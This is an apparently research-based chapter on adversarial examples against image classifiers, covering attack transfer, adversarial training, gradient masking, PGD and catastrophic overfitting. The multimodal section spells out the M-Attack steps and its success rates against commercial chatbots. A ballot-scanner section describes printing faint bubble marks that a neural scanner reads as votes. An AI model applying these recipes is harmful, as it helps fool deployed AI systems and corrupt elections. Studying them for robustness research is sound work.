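The attacks also differ in how far they push the true class down the ranking. On 1,000 photographs at an ε of 16, FGSM gave one Inception v3 network a top-1 error of 65 per cent and a top-5 error of 46 per cent, so the true class was still among the five highest in almost a third of the mistakes. The basic iterative method gave errors of 78 and 76 per cent, so the true class was outside the top five in nearly all of the mistakes.

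### Sled dogs and aeroplanes

ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack, which only raises the loss for the true class, tends to make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted "more interesting mistakes", such as a dog classified as an aeroplane, so they targeted the least likely class.

The cross-entropy gradient explains the preference for similar classes. Each wrong class contributes to it in proportion to the probability the network already gives that class. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.9 for husky, 0.08 for malamute and 0.000001 for airliner. The malamute's logit has 80,000 times the weight of the airliner's in the gradient, so the first step mostly lowers the husky score and raises the malamute score. This makes malamute more probable, which gives it even more weight in the next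 step. The targeted attack avoids this by computing the loss for the airliner directly.

The mistakes in a set of adversarial examples therefore depend on the attacker's goal. With the same network, photographs and ε, one set would suggest that Inception v3 confuses similar breeds, and another that it cannot tell a dog from an aircraft. Neither set is a sample of the errors the network makes on unaltered photographs.

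In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks, from AlexNet to two Vision Transformers, all classified correctly. They attacked each photograph on one network and recorded the class that the other networks gave the altered image. They used PGD with 50 steps and the slower Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the Euclidean size of the change. The two attacks produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a second network.

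Of these, 71.1 per cent fell into one of the fooled network's top five classes for the unaltered photograph. The correct class ranked first, so only four of the 999 wrong classes qualify. The second- and third-ranked classes alone accounted for 59.6 per cent.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's hierarchy, which sorts the classes into groups such as birds and clothing. The last column below gives the share of mistakes that would stay in the same group if they were spread evenly over all the wrong classes.

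| Group of the original photograph | Classes in group | Adversarial examples | Mistakes within the group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 53,294 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 24,436 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Birds | 59 | 22,402 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Clothing | 49 | 12,010 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 3,895 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 3,122 | 12.6% | 1.2% |

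Canines and devices have almost the same number of classes, but the network is far more likely to classify an attacked image of a canine as some kind of canine than to classify an attacked image of a device as some kind of device. Its new predictions for artefacts nevertheless fell within its original top five about as often as those for living things (70.2 against 72.8 per cent). The gap in the table may therefore come more from how the hierarchy groups objects than from any difference in how the attacks work on them.

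Based on these figures, Ozbulak and colleagues argue that a large share of successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet produce plausible misclassifications. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count the same as misreading a road sign. The objection is fair when someone quotes an error rate as a measure of danger. It is weaker against the claim that the networks are unstable, because they all named the breed correctly before the attack.

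Two choices in the experiment probably raised the share of near misses. First, the attacks stopped as soon as a photograph became an adversarial example, and a photograph that has only just crossed a boundary is usually in a neighbouring class. Second, the figures cover only examples that transferred to a different network. Each attack aimed at a chosen class on its source network, but targeted attacks rarely produce the same class on another network, which often chooses the class ranked second for the original photograph instead. The experiment allowed PGD an ε of 38, more than twice the largest value Kurakin and colleagues used after their sweep, to produce enough transferring examples to study.

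### Transfer between four Inception networks

The attack that was strongest against one network transferred least well to others. Kurakin and colleagues trained four networks separately: two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They used each network to make adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs at an ε of 16, then tested those examples on the other three. The transfer rate is the share of examples that the second network also got wrong, counting only photographs that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

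| Top-1 results at ε = 16 | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the attacked network | 62–70% | 73–79% | 99–100% |
| Transfer rate to another network | 47–59% | 30–46% | 9–15% |
| Error of another network on all 1,000 images | 45–55% | 40–51% | 27–35% |

Even the figure of 9 to 15 per cent may overstate the effect of the least-likely-class attack, because the calculation includes photographs that the second network would have misclassified without any attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22 per cent of ordinary validation photographs, so when it is the second network, an error of 30 to 35 per cent means the attack added only about 8 to 13 percentage points.

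If an attacker altered every photograph, FGSM and the basic iterative method would fool a second network about equally often. A smaller share of the iterative method's successful examples transfer, but it fools the first network more often.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit to the source network, with each extra step adapting the image to details of its weights that other networks do not share. The number of steps cannot fully explain their results, because their two iterative attacks take the same steps at the same ε and differ only in their objective, yet the transfer rate drops by about two thirds from one to the other. Changing a prediction from husky to malamute probably exploits a weak distinction that many networks share, whereas the perturbation that changes it from husky to airliner may be specific to one network.

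Transfer also rose with ε. As ε increased from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source network grew by less than 1 per cent, while the number that fooled the second network grew by more than 20 per cent. An attacker without access to the target therefore has a reason to use a larger ε than is needed to fool the source network, although this makes the change more visible.

Researchers have since found ways to make iterative attacks transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them, including averaging the gradient over past steps, altering the image at random before each step, and attacking several networks at once. These methods make the perturbation less likely to depend on the details of a single network.

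### When people notice the change

After the sweep, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in their remaining experiments, including one with photographs of printed images. They judged that changes of this size are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". Studies with human participants suggest this judgment was optimistic.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed each of 330 people 50 images of birds. These were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at an ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each image, participants said whether someone had altered it. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but they caught most of the altered images at an ε of 4 and more than 80 per cent at 8. Four out of five images were altered, which might have encouraged people to say yes, but then they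 would have said yes at an ε of 1 too.

In an earlier, smaller study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for ε from 1 to 8 and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32.

Measured image quality also falls as ε grows. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, structural similarity (which equals 1 for identical images) averaged 0.85 at an ε of 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance, averaged 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at the same settings. The RAID researchers decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. LPIPS deserves some trust here because *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94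 between one version of it and how often people could spot an attack.

However, the ε at which people notice a perturbation depends on the viewing conditions and the attack. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants examples of the noise beforehand and told them what to look for, and the pose study put the original next to the altered image. Someone scrolling past a single picture has neither advantage. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

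This evidence doesn't show when a perturbation changes the true label. Participants in the two surveys judged whether an image had been tampered with or looked different, and did not have to name what it showed. A photograph can be visibly noisy and still clearly show a washing machine. With FGSM, the true label certainly no longer applies by an ε of 128, but in some range below that, whether it applies depends on the class list. A person may still see a dog in an image that is too noisy for them to tell a husky from a malamute. Because ImageNet has many breeds, the assumption that the correct label has not changed is stronger than the assumption that people can still see what the image shows, and it becomes doubtful at a smaller ε.

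### Multimodal models

Multimodal chatbots such as GPT, Claude and Gemini describe pictures in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, and outsiders cannot compute their gradients. An attack's success against older classifiers is a poor guide to its success against these chatbots. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compared several transfer attacks. All of them fooled a standard ImageNet network, but only the paper's own method fooled every commercial service tested.

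Gradient-sign steps can still work on these models if the attacker changes the objective. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, picked a target picture in place of a target class and used three open CLIP models as substitutes for the commercial ones. A CLIP model turns any picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. Each step of their attack, M-Attack, goes as follows:

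1. Cut a random piece, at least half the area, out of the image under attack, and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
2. Compute how similar the two embeddings are in each CLIP model, and average the results.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels, take the sign of the gradient, and move every value in the piece one small step towards greater similarity.
4. Clip the total change to ε.

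This is the 2016 iterative method, except for the cropping and the objective. Li and colleagues ran 300 steps on each of 100 images. They then asked each commercial model to describe both the altered image and the target picture, and had a language model score how similar the two descriptions were. They counted an attack as successful if the score exceeded 0.3 out of 1.

| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
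|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

The threshold is lenient, and the success rates at an ε of 16 fell to 13, 11 and 3 per cent when Li and colleagues required the description to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture. Most descriptions had become closer to the target without fully matching it.

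The cropping was essential. When Li and colleagues matched whole images to whole images, the attack reached the greatest similarity on the open models but the lowest success rate on the commercial ones. An attack can evidently overfit its source models, as Kurakin and colleagues guessed in 2016.

Newer models remain vulnerable, but the order of which are easiest to fool has changed. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), M-Attack at an ε of 16 succeeded on 40 per cent of images with GPT-6 Astra, 40 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 85 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results suggest that the GPT models have become harder to fool since 2025 and the Claude models much easier, although a different language model scored the attacks. An improved version raised the three rates to 60, 61 and 97 per cent, but it replaces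 the plain sign step with Adam, an optimiser that scales each value's step by its recent gradients. At an ε of 4, every attack tested was weak against the two GPT models.

Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack on 1,000 images with a stricter threshold of 0.5. It succeeded on 29.1 per cent of them with GPT 5.4, 42.8 per cent with Claude 4.6 and 38.2 per cent with Gemini 3.1. Averaged over six commercial models, its success rate fell from 39.7 per cent at an ε of 16 to 12.2 per cent at 8. Their own attack, which also uses Adam, averaged 81.4 per cent on the same models at 16 and 47.7 per cent at 8. Plain gradient-sign attacks thus still make current models misdescribe images, but much more often at an ε of 16, where attentive people can notice the perturbation.

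In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described a photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings, after an attack called VISTA altered the images.

Letting a model reason before it answers has helped little. M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 35 per cent in thinking mode and 37 per cent without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the same visual component has misread the picture. When Zhao and colleagues tested the reasoning model o3 with their improved attack, it sometimes mentioned suspicious artefacts but still described the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar result with images made on open CLIP models. Shown a portrait of a woman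 beside a copy altered to resemble a man to CLIP, Claude Opus 4.6 said that they were two different people. When asked which image had been manipulated, all the models tested picked the right one from its visible noise, but they did not connect it with the original.

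## Networks that resist one-step attacks and fail against longer ones

Kurakin and colleagues also tried to defend Inception v3 by training it on adversarial examples. In each batch of 32 photographs, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions, each made by taking one sign step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each adversarial photograph because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε.

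| Top-1 accuracy at ε = 16 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

This network's defence was almost useless against the iterative least-likely-class attack, and against the basic iterative method the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one. Anyone who tested it only with one-step attacks would have concluded that the defence worked and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than one percentage point.

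With twice the usual number of filters in each layer, a network was nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean photographs, but no network came close to this under iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that robustness to iterative attacks might need much larger networks.

### Label leaking

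Another copy of the network, trained on FGSM examples, classified attacked photographs more accurately than clean ones, so FGSM was clearly not finding the worst case. The network's accuracy was 76.6 per cent without an attack, and under FGSM it was 86.2 per cent at an ε of 2, 87.6 at 4, 88.7 at 8 and 87.0 at 16.

Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its signs, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on enough of these perturbations can learn to infer the label from them.

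A single pixel of the cat, chicken and dog classifier shows how. Its weights to the three classes are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the predicted probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the true label is chicken, the slope of the loss for this pixel is 0.78, so FGSM brightens it. If the label is cat, the slope is 2 × (−0.79) − 0.69 + 0.05 = −2.22, and if it is dog, the slope is 0.42 − 0.69 − 0.45 = −0.72, so FGSM darkens the pixel for either label. The direction of the change separates chicken from the other two classes. A network could hardly detect this from one pixel, but in a photograph 150,528 values move up or down by the same amount, and together they form a pattern that depends on the label.

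By the 2016 paper's definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. The remedy is to keep the true label out of the attack. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing FGSM with the network's predicted class instead. Training with the predicted class hardly helped, giving 40.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM at an ε of 16, compared with 36.7 per cent for an undefended network. Training on steps towards a random class or the least likely one raised accuracy to about 72 per cent.

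They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at an ε of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the network made far more errors than this under attack. The effect disappears with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

However, label leaking cannot explain why Inception v3 failed against iterative attacks. The network in the table was trained on steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label, and it still got only 1.5 per cent right.

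### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the shape of the loss around each image. One-step training lowers the loss at a single nearby point, where the sign step ends. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the neighbourhood, or by changing the gradient at the original image so that the step ends somewhere harmless. They found that one-step training tends to produce the second result. The loss surface curves sharply very close to the image, so the gradient there becomes a poor guide to the loss further away. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the model look more robust than it is because the attack relies on that gradient.

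Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, by up to 0.1 either way, and the loss is 1 + 10 × change. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the loss to 2, and darkening it by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0. Now suppose that training changes the slope to −10 within 0.005 of the original value but leaves the loss unchanged for changes larger than 0.01. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 0.1 and ends at a loss of 0, even though brightening the pixel by 0.1 would still raise the loss to 2.

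An attacker who first moves the pixel to a random value within the limit will land outside the reversed stretch 95 per cent of the time, where the slope points in the right direction. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in a one-step attack that takes a small random step before the gradient step. It fooled one-step-trained networks much more often than plain FGSM did. An iterative attack gets a similar benefit by recomputing the gradient as it moves. With a single pixel it could get stuck beside the reversed stretch, but with thousands of values it has many other directions to move in.

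If one-step training masks a network's gradient, one-step examples made on that network should be weak even against other networks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found this with 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 16. The table gives the accuracy of each target network on images made with a separately trained source network.

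| Target network | One-step, undefended source | One-step, defended source | Iterative, undefended source | Iterative, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step-trained | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

One-step images from the defended source did less harm to both targets. With iterative examples, an attacker who trains a substitute in the same way as the target can reduce a defended network's accuracy to 28.5 per cent. This weakens a more hopeful conclusion from 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues argued that iterative examples transfer poorly and that this gives some indirect protection against attackers who cannot see the weights.

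Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by generating some of the one-step training examples on other, already trained networks. The network being trained cannot influence those networks' gradients, so it cannot lower its loss by distorting them. Gradient masking can also arise without adversarial training, for instance when a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss vanishes.

### PGD and the worst case within ε

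Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from what the training should achieve. For each image x, the loss that matters is the highest one within the limit, so the weights should minimise its average over the training images:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum of loss(x + δ), over all changes δ with no value above ε in size ]

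One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss after one sign step, and it fails when that loss is far below the maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues estimated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Take repeated small sign steps that raise the loss, clipping the total change to ε after each one, as in the basic iterative method.
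3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the final image, treating that image as fixed.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the third step even though the worst image changes whenever the weights change. If the search has found the true maximum, the gradient at that point also gives a direction that lowers the maximum itself. PGD does not guarantee finding the true maximum, so the strength of this justification depends on how well the search works.

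The random start takes the search away from the original image, where a masked gradient is most likely to mislead it. It also lets the attacker repeat the search and keep the image with the highest loss. When Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. They concluded from these experiments that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find images with much higher loss, though they did not prove it.

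They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, using seven steps of 2/255 for PGD training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Ranking the two defences by their accuracy under FGSM puts them in the wrong order. The FGSM-trained network leaks labels, so it scores higher with the attack than without it, but it gets every image wrong under PGD. The PGD-trained network scores much lower under FGSM, but loses only about ten more points under a stronger attack. On MNIST, a PGD-trained network classified 98.8 per cent of clean digits correctly, and 89.3 per cent at an ε of 0.3 under the worst of 20 runs of 100 steps each.

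The drawback is the extra computation, since each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an iteration of the now common ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### One-step training with a random start

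Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that training on one-step attacks can produce a network that resists longer ones. They moved each image to a random point within ε, took one gradient-sign step of 1.25 × ε and clipped the total change to ε. After six minutes of training on CIFAR-10, their network had about 45 per cent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, close to the 45.8 per cent of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, lists their network at 43.21 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so gradient masking does not explain the result.

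To mislead an attack with a random start, the network would have to bend the loss around most of the points near an image, not just at the image itself. This makes masking harder to learn but does not rule it out. When Wong, Rice and Kolter increased the step to 2 × ε, accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

### Catastrophic overfitting

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. A network in one-step training steadily becomes more robust at first, but then, within a few epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

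In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent in one epoch. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning that their directions had become unrelated.

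Those directions began to separate 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, too short a time for someone who checks once per epoch to notice. Robustness also disappeared less suddenly for individual images than the average suggests. Images with the smallest margin for the correct class tended to fail first, and images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network.

An attack with more than one step can still miss the problem. Under three PGD steps of 2/255, the collapsed network's accuracy rose to 86 per cent, although ten steps fooled it on most images. By then, FGSM had so little effect that the network was essentially training on clean images.

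*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during the collapse, the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its training images. The one-step perturbation would be the trigger, which fits with label leaking.

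To find out why training does not repair the damage, Pan used a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and measured the network along the way. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5 per cent, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its starting value. Because the training loss changes so little, minimising it puts almost no pressure on the weights to return to a robust state.

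Most remedies make the one-step attack harder to anticipate or closer to the true worst case. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy. Besides random starts, the remedies include larger random noise without the clipping step, penalties on abnormal adversarial examples, step sizes that adapt to each image, and attacks that start from perturbations found earlier in training.

Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. The underlying training method penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none did with it, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45 per cent. On CIFAR-100 the method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation.

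However, the reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too. Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, so those measurements only indirectly support a remedy that works on a different method. The reset also requires running PGD after every epoch, so even this one-step method needs a multi-step attack to check whether it is working.

### Adversarial images that look like the wrong class

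Robust training also changes what adversarial examples look like. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, attacked ordinary and PGD-trained networks with a much larger ε than the one used in training. The resulting images looked like the originals covered in noise when the network was ordinary, but took on recognisable features of the wrong class when it was robust.

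PGD training makes a network rely less on brittle features, so an attacker has to change something more substantial, such as an object's shape. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images had no adversarial examples for a similar reason.

The comparison is good evidence that the network's answer depends partly on features that people recognise, at least along the path from an ordinary photograph to the attacked one. It is little evidence of how often the network resists attacks with a small ε, because measuring that requires attacking many images. A viewer who knows the target class may also be more likely to see it in an ambiguous picture. If the attacked image shows only noise, the network may rely on brittle features, or masked gradients may have sent the attack in the wrong direction.

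Networks look worse when the search starts from noise instead of a photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random pixels and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. Much of the generated images' variation must come from the random starting pixels, because the search stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. Even so, the network classifies all these images as members of the class with high confidence.

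Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the number of directions fell as robust accuracy rose. But even the most robust networks confidently accepted a vast range of images that people would not, and the images resembled their class only for the few classes with the fewest directions. Robust networks usually give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs only 60 to 70 per cent confidence, compared with 95 per cent or more for ordinary networks. A robust network that gives a meaningless image over 90 per cent confidence is therefore more confident about that image than about a typical photograph.

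The resemblance to the wrong class also makes errors harder to count. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the images that AutoAttack made against their best network at 8/255 no longer fitted their original labels. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. If a network gives such an image a new label, the benchmark counts an error even though a person might agree with the network.

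### The best robust accuracy so far

The highest reported accuracies under AutoAttack with a max-norm limit come from networks that either combine multi-step adversarial training with far more images than the original training sets contain or build on earlier robust networks.

| Images | Source | ε | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Amini and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
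| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | Amini and colleagues | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. The operation replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker might use. This raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. But the operation's gradient is zero in the blocked range, so it gives an attack that follows gradients no information about the effect of a larger change. This masking could inflate the gain, so it matters that AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients.

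In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) came within a third of a percentage point of that result without such an operation. They used ten-step adversarial training and 50 million synthetic images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) hold the ImageNet record. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, they trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web and tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. To reduce computation, they did most of the training with two-step attacks on shrunken images, then a short phase of three-step attacks at full size. In trials with a smaller network, using three steps instead of one in the long first phase made no difference to accuracy under PGD, but using one step instead of three in the final phase lowered it from 52.5 to 50.6 per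 cent.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary networks. Without an attack, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and the ImageNet leader was still the one with 62.12 per cent robust accuracy. All these robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack could find errors that AutoAttack missed.

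Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the rest of the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90 per cent, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used for their best network.

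## Ballot scanners and the choice of loss

Gradient masking can arise in an undefended network because the computer rounds a very small number to zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Busting the Paper Ballot* when they attacked classifiers that read votes.

In about two thirds of the United States, voters fill in bubbles on a paper ballot and feed it into a scanner. The scanner cuts out a small picture of each bubble and decides whether it is blank or marked. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know what could go wrong if a neural network made that decision.

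### The data, the classifiers and the attacker

The basic dataset has 42,679 greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, of which 35,429 show blank bubbles and 7,250 show filled ones. A larger set adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial grey patterns close to the boundary between marked and blank. A conventional optical scanner supplied all the labels.

They trained six classifiers on each set. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM), with one weight per pixel plus a constant. Three were convolutional networks: SimpleCNN (about 29,000 weights), ResNet-20 (568,000) and VGG-16 (14.7 million). The last two, CaiT and Twins, were vision transformers with about 56 million weights each.

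After training on bubbles alone, all six models classified filled and blank bubbles correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but their accuracy was below 80 per cent when the test included swatches. Training with swatches raised this to between 91 and 94 per cent for the five neural networks. Real ballots contain ticks, crosses and half-filled bubbles, so a usable scanner needs something like the training with swatches.

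The attacker controls the printing of blank ballots and adds a faint pattern inside the bubble next to a favoured candidate. The bubble looks empty to the voter, but the scanner reads it as marked. If the voter leaves that contest blank, the candidate gains a vote. If the voter chooses the same candidate, nothing changes. If the voter chooses someone else, the scanner detects two marks and returns the ballot as an overvote. A printer cannot make a filled bubble look blank to the scanner, because the voter fills it in after printing. Mahmood and colleagues still included this reverse attack in their digital tests.

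As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, no real voting machine uses any of these six classifiers. They argue that a white-box attack is still realistic because new federal guidelines would require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. But a published description need not include the weights, so an attacker might still have to rely on transfer.

### An attack that leaves the image unchanged

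Mahmood and colleagues first ran 20 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an ε of 0.031, about 8/255, on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the classifier had labelled correctly. At each step, they checked whether the gradient was exactly zero for every pixel. The table shows how many bubbles had an all-zero gradient on the first step.

| Classifier | Training data | Filled bubbles (of 500) | Blank bubbles (of 500) |
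|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Bubbles only | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Bubbles only | 500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles only | 500 | 500 |
| SVM | With swatches | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | With swatches | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | With swatches | 23 | 156 |

In every case where all 500 bubbles had a zero gradient, the network's confidence was exactly 1. The sign of zero is taken as zero, so the gradient-sign step leaves every pixel unchanged. Each later step starts from the same image and computes the same zero gradient, so after 20 steps the attack returns the original bubble. The evaluation then counts that bubble as correctly classified under attack.

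They also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at values of ε from 4/255 to 255/255. Under cross-entropy, the VGG-16 trained with swatches had a robust accuracy of zero at 64/255 but 45.3 per cent at 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every change allowed at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker can turn any picture into any other, such as a filled bubble into a blank one, so any classifier that doesn't always give the same answer has a true robust accuracy of zero. The ResNet-20 trained on bubbles alone nevertheless scored 100 per cent.

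The zero gradients explain some of these scores almost exactly. SimpleCNN trained with swatches was 49.8 per cent accurate at both 32/255 and 64/255, as it would be if the attack left 498 of the 1,000 bubbles unchanged and succeeded on all the others. For ResNet-20 trained with swatches, 179 of 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient on the first step, and accuracy under plain PGD was 16.6 per cent for every ε from 4/255 to 255/255.

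FGSM reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on bubbles alone to zero at 255/255, even though the gradient was zero on all 1,000 bubbles and should have given FGSM no direction to follow. The FGSM run may have computed the gradient slightly differently.

### How the gradient becomes zero

For each logit, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. Take a filled bubble, for which the correct answer is 1 for "mark" and 0 for "blank", and suppose the "mark" logit is higher by a gap g. Then:

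probability of blank = 1 / (1 + exp(g)), which is close to exp(−g) when g is large

The slope is minus this probability for the "mark" logit and plus this probability for the "blank" logit. In exact arithmetic it is never zero. But the usual 32-bit format cannot represent a positive number smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and it rounds any number within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to 1.

| Gap between logits | Exact probability of blank | Computed slope, "mark" logit | Computed slope, "blank" logit |
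|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, the confidence has already rounded to exactly 1, so the slope for the "mark" logit is 1 − 1 = 0. The slope for the "blank" logit is tiny but not zero, and because a gradient-sign attack ignores the slope's size, it can still raise the "blank" score. Losing half the gradient could in principle reverse the attack's direction for some pixels, but in a two-class network, whatever raises one logit usually lowers the other.

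At a gap of 110, both slopes are zero. Backpropagation multiplies them by the weights of each earlier layer, so every pixel's slope is zero too.

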